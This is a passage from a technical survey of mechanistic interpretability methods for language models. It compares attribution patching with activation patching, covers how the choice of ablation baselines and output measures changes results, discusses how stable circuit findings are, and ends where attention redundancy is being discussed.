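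With both repairs, the method is called AtP\*. It needs one extra backward pass per layer, although reusing intermediate results nearly halves the added computation. The evaluation measured how quickly AtP\* led to the components with the largest measured effects, not whether its scores had the right size. Finding nine-tenths of the top components took far less checking than finding all of them, so the misses were a small minority. But a low overall miss rate gives little reassurance about a claim concerning a single query or key with saturated attention.

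### A weak fit in 2023

A method can rank components well and still estimate their effects poorly, as an early test showed. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored edges, the connections between pairs of components. In a small model that completes Python documentation, attribution patching explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the activation patching scores (R² = 0.27). The fitted line suggested that it overestimated effects by about a factor of two. For the most extreme edge, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the activation moved towards its altered value, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the effect.

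Even so, on two of three tasks, keeping the highest-scoring edges was better than ACDC, an automated search based on activation patching, at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. Syed and colleagues found this surprising for an approximation. Recovering a circuit only requires the right edges to rank near the top, and the hand-found circuits used as the reference were imperfect.

The linear approximation breaks down completely when researchers measure ablation effects by the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the altered model's. This divergence is zero when the predictions match and positive otherwise, so the clean run is at the minimum, where every gradient is zero. Attribution patching therefore gives every component a score of zero, whatever effect removing it would have.

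### Fourteen comparisons in 2026

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (June 2026) offers much broader evidence. It compares the two methods on attention heads in fourteen model-task pairs, using six models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks are indirect object identification, completing a span of years with a later year, and completing a fact. The output measure is the log-probability of the correct token. For each pair, the study averages the absolute errors in the estimated scores of the five heads with the largest measured effects, then divides by the range of measured effects across heads.

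These errors range from 7 to 69 per cent, and much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. The error is not reliably smaller in larger models. On factual completion, for example, it is 61 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and 42 per cent in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The last two columns of the table show the effect of adding the curvature term, either once for the whole change or separately over five smaller steps.

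| Task | Pairings | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5 | 15–22% | 6–47% | 3–18% |
| Later year | 4 | 7–44% | 1–34% | 7–23% (3 pairings) |
| Factual completion | 5 | 42–69% | 36–66% | 32–64% |

The large errors on factual completion may not all come from nonlinearity. The study also ran integrated gradients along each head's own path, which must approach the exact ablation result as the number of steps grows. On the three factual pairings tested this way, the error with ten steps was still 32 to 64 per cent, each time within half a percentage point of the error with the five-step correction. On indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, the error stayed at about 18 per cent when the number of steps rose from 10 to 35. If nonlinearity were the only cause, the error should have kept shrinking. A mismatch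 between the calculations and the reference measurements, for example in which token positions they replace, would produce this pattern. The upper end of the range may therefore overstate the error caused by the linear approximation.

In GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimates the effect of head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11), which Wang and colleagues identified as part of the model's mechanism for the indirect object task. Activation patching gives L4H11 a score of 0.765, the seventh-largest effect of the 144 heads, but attribution patching gives it 0.174 and ranks it 27th. A researcher who checked only attribution patching's top 20 heads would have missed it, even though that list includes 19 of the true top 20. Adding the curvature term raises the score to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, which puts the head in the top 20 but still understates its effect by almost half.

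The study traces errors mainly to the later layers. For neurons, it compared the curvature of the whole network's response with that of the neuron's own activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. The study concludes that corrections based on the component alone must fail.

This conclusion is hard to avoid for attention heads, since any nonlinearity that distorts a head's score lies after its output. The comparison is less convincing for neurons. By the chain rule, the activation function contributes its own curvature multiplied by the neuron's influence on the output, and the study's simple local correction leaves out that multiplier. The error is also 33 to 35 per cent before the activation function and only 4 to 6 per cent after it, which suggests that most of the error for neurons arises in the activation function.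 The study also compared the curvature correction with AtP\* on head outputs, where the correction reduced the error by 77 per cent and AtP\* reduced it by 34 per cent. This comparison has a similar weakness, because the main repair in AtP\* is for queries and keys, which were not scored.

### Flagging an estimate that may be wrong

The curvature term can serve as a warning as well as a correction. *When Attribution Patching Lies* defines a reliability score, although a high value means the estimate is unreliable:

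- Reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |attribution patching estimate|)

This ratio is the size of the first omitted term divided by the size of the estimate. If it is far below 1, the estimate is probably sound. If it is near 1, including the omitted term could roughly double the estimate or cancel it. The ratio for L4H11 is 1.32.

The score was tested on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, where an estimate counted as bad if it was off by more than 50 per cent. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of the components. It caught 89 per cent of the bad estimates (its recall), and 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were bad (its precision). For every 1,000 components, there would be 144 bad estimates among the 400 flagged and about 18 among the other 600. The chance that an estimate is bad therefore falls from 16 per cent before the check to 3 per cent for a component that passes it.

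These rates depend on the mix of components, and on other sets the same threshold flagged 7 to 19 per cent. The score did much better when components were grouped by the size of their measured effects and the quarter with the smallest effects was excluded. In that quarter, a tiny absolute error can be a large relative one. Most claims are about important components, and for these the score is more useful than its 36 per cent precision suggests.

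The one-step correction needs more caution, because it raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent on indirect object identification in Pythia-410M. The activation changed so much that the curvature at the starting point poorly represented the curvature along the rest of the path. For example, if an attention score falls from 2 to −6, the true change in the attention weight is −0.88, and the gradient's estimate of −0.84 is nearly right. The curvature term subtracts another 2.56, giving −3.40, although a weight can't fall by more than 1.

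Splitting the change into smaller steps and recalculating the slope and curvature at each one fixed the problem. Five steps reduced the error in Pythia-410M to 18 per cent. For the saturated weight that starts at 6, five steps give −0.92, close to the true −0.88. The bound on the remainder shrinks with the square of the number of steps, but each step takes as much computation as the original correction.

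### Two robot models with opposite results

A good fit in one model is weak evidence about another, even on the same task. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) ran the same comparison on two robot-control models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. Both were fine-tuned on the same household tasks and were tested with instructions altered in the same ways, such as by reversing directions or replacing nouns. The researchers patched the attention output of selected layers and measured how far the predicted movement departed from a recorded demonstration.

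The correlation between attribution patching and activation patching was 0.95 in GR00T, but in π0.5 it was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. In four of π0.5's layers, attribution patching estimated that reversing directions had almost no effect, while activation patching measured a strongly negative effect. Excluding the direction changes left the correlation at 0.10, so they did not fully explain why it was low. The rank correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.25 but remained statistically uncertain.

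The study suggests that nonlinear responses build up over the many layers between an early component and the output, since some of the worst underestimates in π0.5 were in its earliest layers. The output measure could also contribute, because the gradient of a loss that training has minimised tends to be small, although GR00T uses the same type of loss and doesn't have this problem. A researcher who relied on the GR00T result, or on the 0.983 correlation in Llama-3.1-70B, would have trusted the approximation in π0.5, where its scores had almost no relation to the measured effects.

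### Errors that many components share

Correlation with ablation also doesn't show whether attribution patching overstates every component's effect by the same amount, because a constant error doesn't change the correlation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026) found that in about half of the prompt and layer combinations it tested in Gemma-2-9B, at least three-quarters of the neurons had errors with the same sign.

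The study uses this to correct the estimates. In each layer of 14,336 neurons, it measures 256 exactly. It chooses 64 of them, spread evenly from the lowest attribution scores to the highest, to estimate the typical error, and the other 192 are the neurons with the highest scores. It then shifts the estimates for all unmeasured neurons by the median error in the sample of 64. This reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent on three tasks, compared with using the same computing time to measure only the highest-scoring neurons. The reductions were 11 to 24 per cent in a 14-billion-parameter model and 14 to 18 per cent in a 32-billion-parameter one.

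How the researchers chose the sample mattered. When they estimated the shift from the highest-scoring neurons instead, the average error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on indirect object identification in Gemma. Researchers usually confirm the top-scoring components with activation patching. This gives exact scores for those components, but the errors it reveals are a poor guide to the errors in the unchecked scores.

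Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove the problem either, because a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. For attention heads in two other models, the researchers measured errors on 50 groups of prompts and used them to correct average effects on 100 new groups. On factual completion, this cut the error in the averages by 75 to 79 per cent without any exact measurements on the new prompts. On indirect object identification, it raised the error by 52 per cent in one of the models. The researchers think selection bias caused the increase, because they had mostly measured heads on prompts where those heads had large attribution scores.

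Even before any correction, the summed error for Gemma's neurons in this study was only 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of the summed effects. A single neuron is a small component, so replacing one seldom changes the inputs to later layers enough for their nonlinearity to matter much. The linear approximation is therefore less likely to mislead a researcher who studies neurons like these than one who patches whole layers.

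### Screen, flag, measure

None of this is necessary in a small model, because ablating every head in GPT-2 small takes minutes at most. When a model has too many components to ablate, the work has three steps.

| Step | What to do | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Run attribution patching on every component | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| Screen queries and keys | Recompute the attention weights exactly | Less than two more forward passes |
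| Flag | Calculate the reliability score | About three times the cost of a backward pass |
| Measure | Ablate the flagged components, the top scorers and a sample spread across all scores | One forward pass per component |

The compute figure for flagging assumes that one calculation covers all the components together. Each component's curvature term then also includes its interactions with the others, and separating these out requires a calculation for every component, which takes longer than ablating the components. In Qwen3-8B, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* found that one curvature calculation took as long as about 15 exact measurements run in batches. Once a score has been flagged, adding the curvature term to it takes no extra compute, but for a component that a claim depends on, an exact measurement is better and faster.

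The sample can reveal when the screen has failed in general, as it did in π0.5. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating every neuron in a layer took between 53 and 125 seconds depending on the task, while 256 exact measurements with the shift took 1 to 3 seconds. A sample of that size can still miss a single important component with a low score. To limit this risk, Kramár and colleagues set aside the top 1,024 components, replace random subsets of the rest, and compare the results with and without each component in the subset. They use the differences to calculate an upper limit on any effect they could have missed, at a chosen level of confidence. The calculation assumes that the effects of components replaced together roughly add up.

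A claim about one named component needs much less testing. If the paper ablated that component on the prompts in question, the component's score for the baseline used doesn't depend on the linear approximation. If the only support is that attribution patching and direct logit attribution agree, ablating the component takes one more forward pass per prompt, plus whatever computation the baseline requires.

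## Varying the baseline, the output measure and the prompts

Even an exact ablation result depends on the baseline, the output measure and the prompts. Methods can agree because they share these settings, and changing one setting can change all their results at once.

### A head that always adds the same amount

Suppose a researcher studies how a model chooses between "is" and "are", and tests the model only on sentences with singular subjects, where "is" is correct. One attention head writes the same vector on every sentence, singular or plural, and this vector raises the logit of "is" by 3 relative to the logit of "are". For simplicity, assume that no later component responds to the head.

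| Method | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | None, which is equivalent to zero | 3 |
| Zero ablation | Zero | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Gradient times activation | Zero | 1 × (3 − 0) = 3 |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Activation patching | The head's output on a plural sentence | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Attribution patching | The head's output on a plural sentence | 1 × (3 − 3) = 0 |

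The scores with a zero baseline match exactly, and so do the other three, but the two groups disagree. The baseline causes this split. Gradient times activation is attribution patching with a zero baseline, so ablation and attribution patching each appear in both groups. Direct logit attribution would also give 0 if the researcher subtracted the head's average output before projecting.

Both groups of scores are accurate. The model favours "is" by 3 more than it would without the head, so its output depends on the head. But the head doesn't help the model tell singular subjects from plural ones, and on a plural sentence it adds 3 to the wrong answer. A paper would therefore be wrong to cite the scores of 3 as evidence that the head detects singular subjects, or the zeros as evidence that the output doesn't depend on the head.

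*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the same split in a tiny transformer whose correct circuit is known because the model was compiled from a program. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampled ablation of this connection therefore changes nothing, but zero ablation removes position information that the model needs. An earlier evaluation had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit and penalized three search methods for missing it, although all three used or approximated resampled ablation. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score single connections and removed from the reference circuit the connections that only zero ablation requires. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

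### How often zero and mean ablation differ

Most heads' outputs have a constant part and a part that varies with the prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes a head's output as a reference mean plus the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If the rest of the model responds linearly, the two ablation scores differ by the mean's contribution to the logit difference.

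Averaging mean-ablation scores over prompts can hide even the varying part. If every prompt has the same correct and wrong answers, and the mean is taken over those prompts, the deviations from the mean cancel out. If the response is also linear, the average score is exactly zero, however much the head's output varies. In the example above, a researcher could avoid this by taking the mean over both singular and plural sentences.

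In some models, it hardly matters whether ablation sets a unit to zero or to its mean activation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1 per cent of units it had linked to each of many grammatical phenomena, and compared the resulting drops in accuracy under the two baselines. The drops correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where the average activations were within about 0.0001 of zero. The two baselines were therefore almost identical in these models, so the match adds little evidence. The correlation was 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero. The GPT-2 result matters because many of the field's standard results come from that model.

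*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found similar results with zero and mean ablation. Ablating five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on maths word problems by 41 per cent with zeros and 36 per cent with means. *Successor Heads* (2023) compared mean with resampled ablation and found that its estimates of indirect effects differed by at most about one percentage point. But mean and resampled ablation both preserve any constant contribution a head makes, so we can't tell from their agreement whether it makes one.

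In other cases, the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline. In *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, a LessWrong post about Gemma-2-2B, whether there seemed to be a circuit for continuing a repeated sequence depended on the baseline. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tested twelve circuits from several model families. All had recovery scores of at least 0.91 under patching, but their scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00 when everything outside the circuit was set to zero.

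*Thinking Sparks!* shows that researchers can also choose a baseline after seeing results. In its preliminary tests, mean ablation barely separated heads linked to reasoning from those already active in the base model. Ablating either set lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. The study then used zero ablation, and it interprets a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely. That interpretation is suitably narrow, but a difference between the groups is weaker evidence when researchers have already set aside a baseline that barely showed it.

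### What each baseline asks

| Baseline | Question it answers | Risk of unfamiliar states | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Does the output depend on anything the component writes? | High if its usual output is far from zero | Removes constant contributions and needs no other prompts |
| Mean | Does the output depend on how the component varies over a dataset? | Moderate, since the model may never produce the average | Preserves what all the prompts have in common |
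| Resampled | What happens if the component responds to a different prompt? | Lower, but the new activation can conflict with the rest of the run | Uses an activation the model really produces |
| Noise | Which activations restore the answer after random noise obscures key words? | High | Needs no matched prompt |
| Matched prompt | Does the component carry the detail that differs between two prompts? | Low | Isolates one detail |
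| Optimal | How well can the model do with the best constant in the component's place? | Low, because training picks the least damaging value | Works without matched prompts |

Setting an irrelevant component to zero can disrupt later components that the behaviour needs. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that maintaining performance required keeping more components when the others were replaced with zeros rather than means. But Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared zero, mean and resampled ablation with a method of their own, in language and vision models, and found that the least damaging choice depended on the model and on how much they removed.

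### Noise against matched prompts

With a noise baseline, the researcher adds large random numbers to the embeddings of a few key words, runs the model, and then restores clean activations to see which ones bring the answer back. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used this method to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of prompts that swap one subject for another, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The effect of restoring MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak barely stood out when they swapped subjects. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

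Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the model in states that never occur in training, and looked for signs of this in the indirect object task. In GPT-2 small, heads called name movers copy a name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads give 58 per cent of their attention to the correct name. When noise obscured the second mention of the other name, they gave 26 per cent to the correct name and 21 per cent to the other. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced that mention with the correct name, the name movers kept their usual attention pattern, with the roles of the two names exchanged.

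Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovered the whole logit difference when words had been swapped, but only about half of it when noise had been added. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they don't claim that noise always exaggerates a peak. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping words gave the sharper result. They recommend using matched prompts where possible.

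Patching between matched prompts also misses some components. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that respond to which leader the sentence names, but not those that only establish that the answer is a country.

The results also depend on which words are changed. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second mention of the subject in the indirect object task, they missed most of the name movers. When they altered the first two names instead, almost every combination of techniques found all three name movers. *CircuitSteer* (2026) looked for features behind sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B by contrasting multiple-choice prompts with other text. When the other text was a poor match, ordinary prose rather than multiple-choice questions, the features it selected had no effect on the behaviour.

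### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that replacing an activation can hurt a model in two ways. Deletion removes information that the model needs about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives signals that contradict each other. An importance score should measure deletion alone, so they look for the replacement that causes the least damage:

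- Optimal baseline: b\* = the value of b that minimises the average of D(x, b) over prompts x

Here D(x, b) is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions on prompt x and its predictions with the component fixed at b. There is no formula for b\*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. On the same prompts, a zero, mean or resampled baseline does at least as much damage as b\*. Zero and the mean are among the constants that b\* is chosen from. A resampled baseline takes a random value, so its expected damage is an average over possible constants and can't be below the minimum.

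In GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, optimal ablation of the median component did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampled ablation and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. Its ranking of components was also the closest to the ranking from matched prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

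Li and Janson attribute all of the extra damage from the other baselines to spoofing. This follows only if importance means the information a component carries about the prompt. For the head that always adds 3, the optimal baseline is the head's usual output, so optimal ablation finds no damage. Zero ablation measures the 3, which would then count as spoofing even though the model depends on it. KL divergence also has no sign, so the score doesn't indicate whether a component supports the right answer or works against it.

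The case is stronger for whole circuits. Li and Janson compared hand-built circuits with the best circuits of the same size that a search could find. For the indirect object task, the search reduced the damage by only 29 per cent compared with the hand-built circuit when optimal constants replaced everything outside the circuit. With the other baselines, it found smaller circuits that reduced the damage by 84 to 85 per cent. If the hand-built circuits do contain the important components, most of their apparent failure came from the replacement values.

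### How the output measure changes the ranking

The same change in the logit difference can look large or small on another measure. Suppose a model can choose only between two tokens, and removing a component lowers the logit difference by 2.

| Logit difference before and after | Fall in probability | Fall in log probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 1 to −1 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
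| −3 to −5 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 0.05 |

The probability of the correct answer barely changes when it is already near 0 or 1, whereas the log probability barely changes only when the probability is near 1. The choice of measure therefore affects which prompts count most in an average, and all methods that use the same measure share that weighting.

Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads on the indirect object task. Zhang and Nanda restored clean activations to a run with an altered name, in which the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03. No head could therefore lower that probability by more than 0.03, and their cut-off for detection was a fall of 0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so they missed it. When they replaced all the names, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they missed both heads,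 though they still found them using the logit difference. Attribution patching on probability would probably miss them too, and its agreement with activation patching would look like confirmation.

The output measure can also change where an effect appears. In the experiments on facts, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.3 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.2 times when measured by logit difference.

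The logit difference is limited too, because it depends on which wrong answer is chosen. A head that raises the logits of all names in the sentence equally scores zero if the comparison is "Mary" against "John", but scores positive if the wrong answer is "Alice", a name that isn't in the sentence. Direct logit attribution, ablation and attribution patching would all switch from zero to positive together. KL divergence needs no wrong answer because it covers the whole vocabulary, but it can't distinguish components that help the model answer correctly from those that hinder it, and attribution patching on it gives zero at the clean run. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which studies how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities because logits reveal components that demote an answer, and comparing the two measures separates changes in particular answers from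 shifts across the whole vocabulary.

The order of averaging and dividing also affects a circuit's recovery score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging across prompts before dividing gives 2/2.05, or 98 per cent recovery. Dividing first gives 75 per cent and 1,000 per cent, which average to about 538 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that this choice substantially changed the score of the hand-built indirect object circuit, and that individual prompts could score tens of thousands of per cent.

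### Prompts and units

That circuit had originally scored 87 per cent. Miller and colleagues got different results when they changed one choice at a time, such as replacing the mean with resampled activations or ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero. The circuit also scored consistently higher on sentences that name the subject first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed used exactly the same procedure.

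Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much an edge's effect varies between prompts in GPT-2 small. With exact patching, the standard deviation was typically about half the mean. With attribution patching, it was often larger than the mean. They then re-ran an automated circuit search on random resamples of the same prompts, across three models and three tasks. They measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56, and they tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

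Their most striking figures need more care because they come from very small circuits. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing the search settings lowered the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.086 on one task, where circuits of 10 and 28 edges share 3, and to 0.071 on another, where circuits of 9 and 6 edges share 1. On the second task, every circuit also disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. These circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour, so their disagreement with each other is weak evidence about how the model produces it.

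Details that should be irrelevant can also change a result. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) ran attribution patching on the indirect object task several times, changing only the names in the prompts, and got different circuits.

The choice of unit can make every method miss an effect. If two neurons in an MLP layer add 2 and −2 to the logit difference, the layer's total is zero. Direct logit attribution, zero ablation and gradient times activation will all score the layer at zero if no later component responds to its output, but scoring each neuron separately will reveal both effects with all three methods. Scoring groups of layers can also make a weak result stronger. When Zhang and Nanda restored five MLP layers of GPT-2 XL together, the peak effect was 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects.

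The difference can be far larger for circuits. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested circuits for copying a sequence in five Pythia models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Keeping all outgoing connections of the selected components, rather than only the selected connections, raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two teams that made this choice differently could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same circuit works.

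### Fifteen thousand analyses of one task

The studies above mostly change one or two settings at a time. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, crossed seven choices on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, taking every option from a published implementation and fixing the analysis plan in advance. Of the 18,480 planned combinations, 15,840 remained after one of the seven search objectives crashed every time. A rule for choosing circuit size found no acceptable circuit in 8,279 of these. For the other 7,561, fixed code turned the circuit into a claim, a short statement of the kind that a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each claim gives the part of the model where most of the circuit lies and the circuit's number of components.

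The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their edges. This is about 13 times the overlap expected by chance for circuits of the median size, but far too little to call them the same circuit. The most common claim, at 41 per cent of the total, was that the behaviour comes from many components in early layers. The next most common, at 28 per cent, was that it comes from a few components in late layers. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different claims 73 per cent of the time.

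| Choice | Options planned | Pairs with different claims when both use the same option |
|---|---|---|
| Output measure | 4 | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 7 | 70.2% |
| Rule for circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of altered prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

The output measure influenced the claims most, but it accounted for only 0.7 per cent of the variation in circuit size, the study's measure of structure. The combination of ablation type and altered prompt accounted for 79 per cent of that variation. Standardising the ablation type and altered prompt would therefore leave most of the disagreement between claims in place.

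Circuit size explains much of the contrast between early and late layers. Judging by the study's counts, most claims about many early components came from circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges, while claims about a few late components came from some of the smallest circuits, often with ten edges. Both kinds of claim can be true of the same model, because it could depend most on a few late edges and also have weaker contributions from many early ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored what the claims said about size, 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed about which layers matter. This figure is a better guide to real contradiction than the 73 per cent.

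Bayat Makou and colleagues raise another objection, that different circuits can do the same job. They extracted 75 circuits using words of different frequency. The circuits looked different, but a core shared across most frequency bands recovered at least 99 per cent of performance in all but the smallest model. Mahale replies that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* don't behave alike, because the examples they get right match hardly more often than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015). This is weak evidence, because at the smallest size the circuits were right only about half the time and so had little function to share, while at the largest they were right 95 per cent of the time and differed only in their rare mistakes.

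The study has other limits. It covers one model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160m. The rule for circuit size rejected 78 per cent of analyses under one output measure and almost none under another, so the surviving claims are an uneven sample. All the search methods belong to the attribution patching family, so the study doesn't show how often ablation would have settled a disagreement. The circuits do carry information about the model, though, because 27 per cent of pairs gave different claims, compared with 42 per cent for random circuits of equal size.

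The main lesson for someone judging a single paper is that a competent researcher could defend the settings behind each of the 7,561 claims. Agreement between two methods under one combination of settings does not test any other combination.

### Agreement from breaking ties

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found an agreement that came from the order of a list. They trained transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs, then compared circuits from an ordinary model with those from a version in which three-quarters of the weights were zero. For each circuit, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections. The two models' lists overlapped by 0.67 on average.

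But many heads had equal scores, and the code broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, so it would tend to fill the remaining places in both models with the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, with the circuits and scores unchanged. The same could happen when two importance methods each list their top 20 components, if several of those components have scores of zero or the researcher rounds the scores.

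Some of their other results were more stable. They ranked three training procedures by the size of the resulting circuits. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated one extraction or changed how they represented attention in another, but it changed when they tightened the limit on how much performance a circuit could lose. A stable ranking by size doesn't show that the circuits contain the same components. Sheng and Fu recommend that papers state the extraction rule, the cut-off, the treatment of ties, the level of comparison and a random baseline.

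### A minimum set of variations

| Setting | What to run | What a changed score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Zero, the mean over varied prompts, and a matched prompt | The component makes a constant contribution, or carries a different detail |
| Altered detail | At least two different changes to the prompt | The component tracks one detail and not the other |
| Output measure | The logit difference with two wrong answers, and log probability | The component favours a type of answer, or mainly affects other tokens |
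| Prompts | A second form that reverses an obvious regularity, and random resamples | The component follows the regularity, or a few prompts produce the score |
| Unit | One level finer, such as neurons within a layer | Contributions cancel inside the larger unit |

Varying these settings takes little computation when the claim is about one component. Each ablation run produces all the logits, so every output measure can be calculated from the same run, and resampling the prompts only requires averaging the saved scores again. The baselines and altered details are worth testing in every combination rather than one at a time, because Mahale found that their combination had by far the largest effect on circuit size. Every method in the comparison should change settings together. Otherwise, a mismatch between baselines or the error of a linear approximation can look like evidence about the component.

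Scores can change between variations even when the claim being tested is true. If a head carries the number of the subject, its score should be clearly positive when the altered prompt changes the subject from singular to plural, and near zero when it changes only the verb's tense. The head that always adds 3 would score zero on both. Before running the variations, researchers should write down which scores they expect to change, since almost any pattern is easy to explain afterwards.

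## Removing components together to find redundancy, self-repair and erasure

Single ablations and gradients both change one component at a time, so both can miss two components that could each produce the behavior alone. Varying the baseline, the output measure and the prompts does not solve this problem if every test still removes only one component.

Judea Pearl's book *Causality* uses a firing squad to illustrate the problem. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would be fatal. The prisoner would survive only if both soldiers held fire, so testing one soldier at a time makes both look harmless.

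For any two components:

- Joint effect = effect of removing the first + effect of removing the second + interaction

In the firing squad, this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1. Adding up the single scores gives the right total only if the interaction is zero. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version, in which every subset of two or more components can have its own interaction. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets, so nobody can measure them all.

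### Attention that shifts to an identical value

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same thing happens inside a single attention head. A head's output is an average of the values at earlier tokens, weighted by attention. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If a researcher removes the attention score of either the first or the second token, its weight moves to the other, which has the same value, and the output is still 1. Removing both scores moves all the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

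The gradient misses this too. Let z be the output measure, aⱼ the attention score of token j, sⱼ its weight, and gⱼ the rate at which z changes with that weight. Then:

- ∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

For the first token, the gradient is zero because the second token adds nothing to the sum, since g is 1 for both, and the third adds nothing because its weight is 0. Raising the first score slightly increases the first weight by exactly as much as it decreases the second, so the two changes cancel. Saturation is not the cause, since an attention weight responds most strongly to a change in score when it is 0.5.

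More careful single-score methods also give zero. Calculating the new attention weights exactly, as AtP\* does, gives changes of −0.5 and +0.5, which cancel when multiplied by their gradients. Integrated gradients along the path of this one score must equal its ablation effect, which is zero. All these methods agree exactly, and their results would support the false claim that neither score matters to the output.

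Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient is small whenever all the tokens with appreciable weight contribute about equally, even if their values are not identical. For example, attention scores of 4, 4 and 0 give weights of about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. The gradient for each of the first two scores is then only 0.0045, but the output would fall from 0.99 to 0 if neither of those tokens received any attention.

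Direct logit attribution credits the head with the full contribution of 1. It can also split this by source token, giving 0.5 to each of the first two. But it gives no score to the queries and keys that set the attention weights, or to the earlier components that shaped them. The redundancy is in these unscored parts, so a high score for the head doesn't show which earlier components directed its attention.

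Edin and colleagues tested for the effect in several language models by removing the two largest attention scores separately and then together. In the cases they had flagged as redundant, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. They found such cases in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

These counts depend on the definition. A set of attention weights counted if it included one of the most important 1 per cent and at least two weights above 0.01, and if g was nearly equal across all the weights above 0.01. Edin and colleagues say they chose the thresholds only to get a countable set of examples. The counts therefore show that the situation is common, but they don't measure the proportion of important components that researchers miss because of it.

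### A gradient that imitates joint removal

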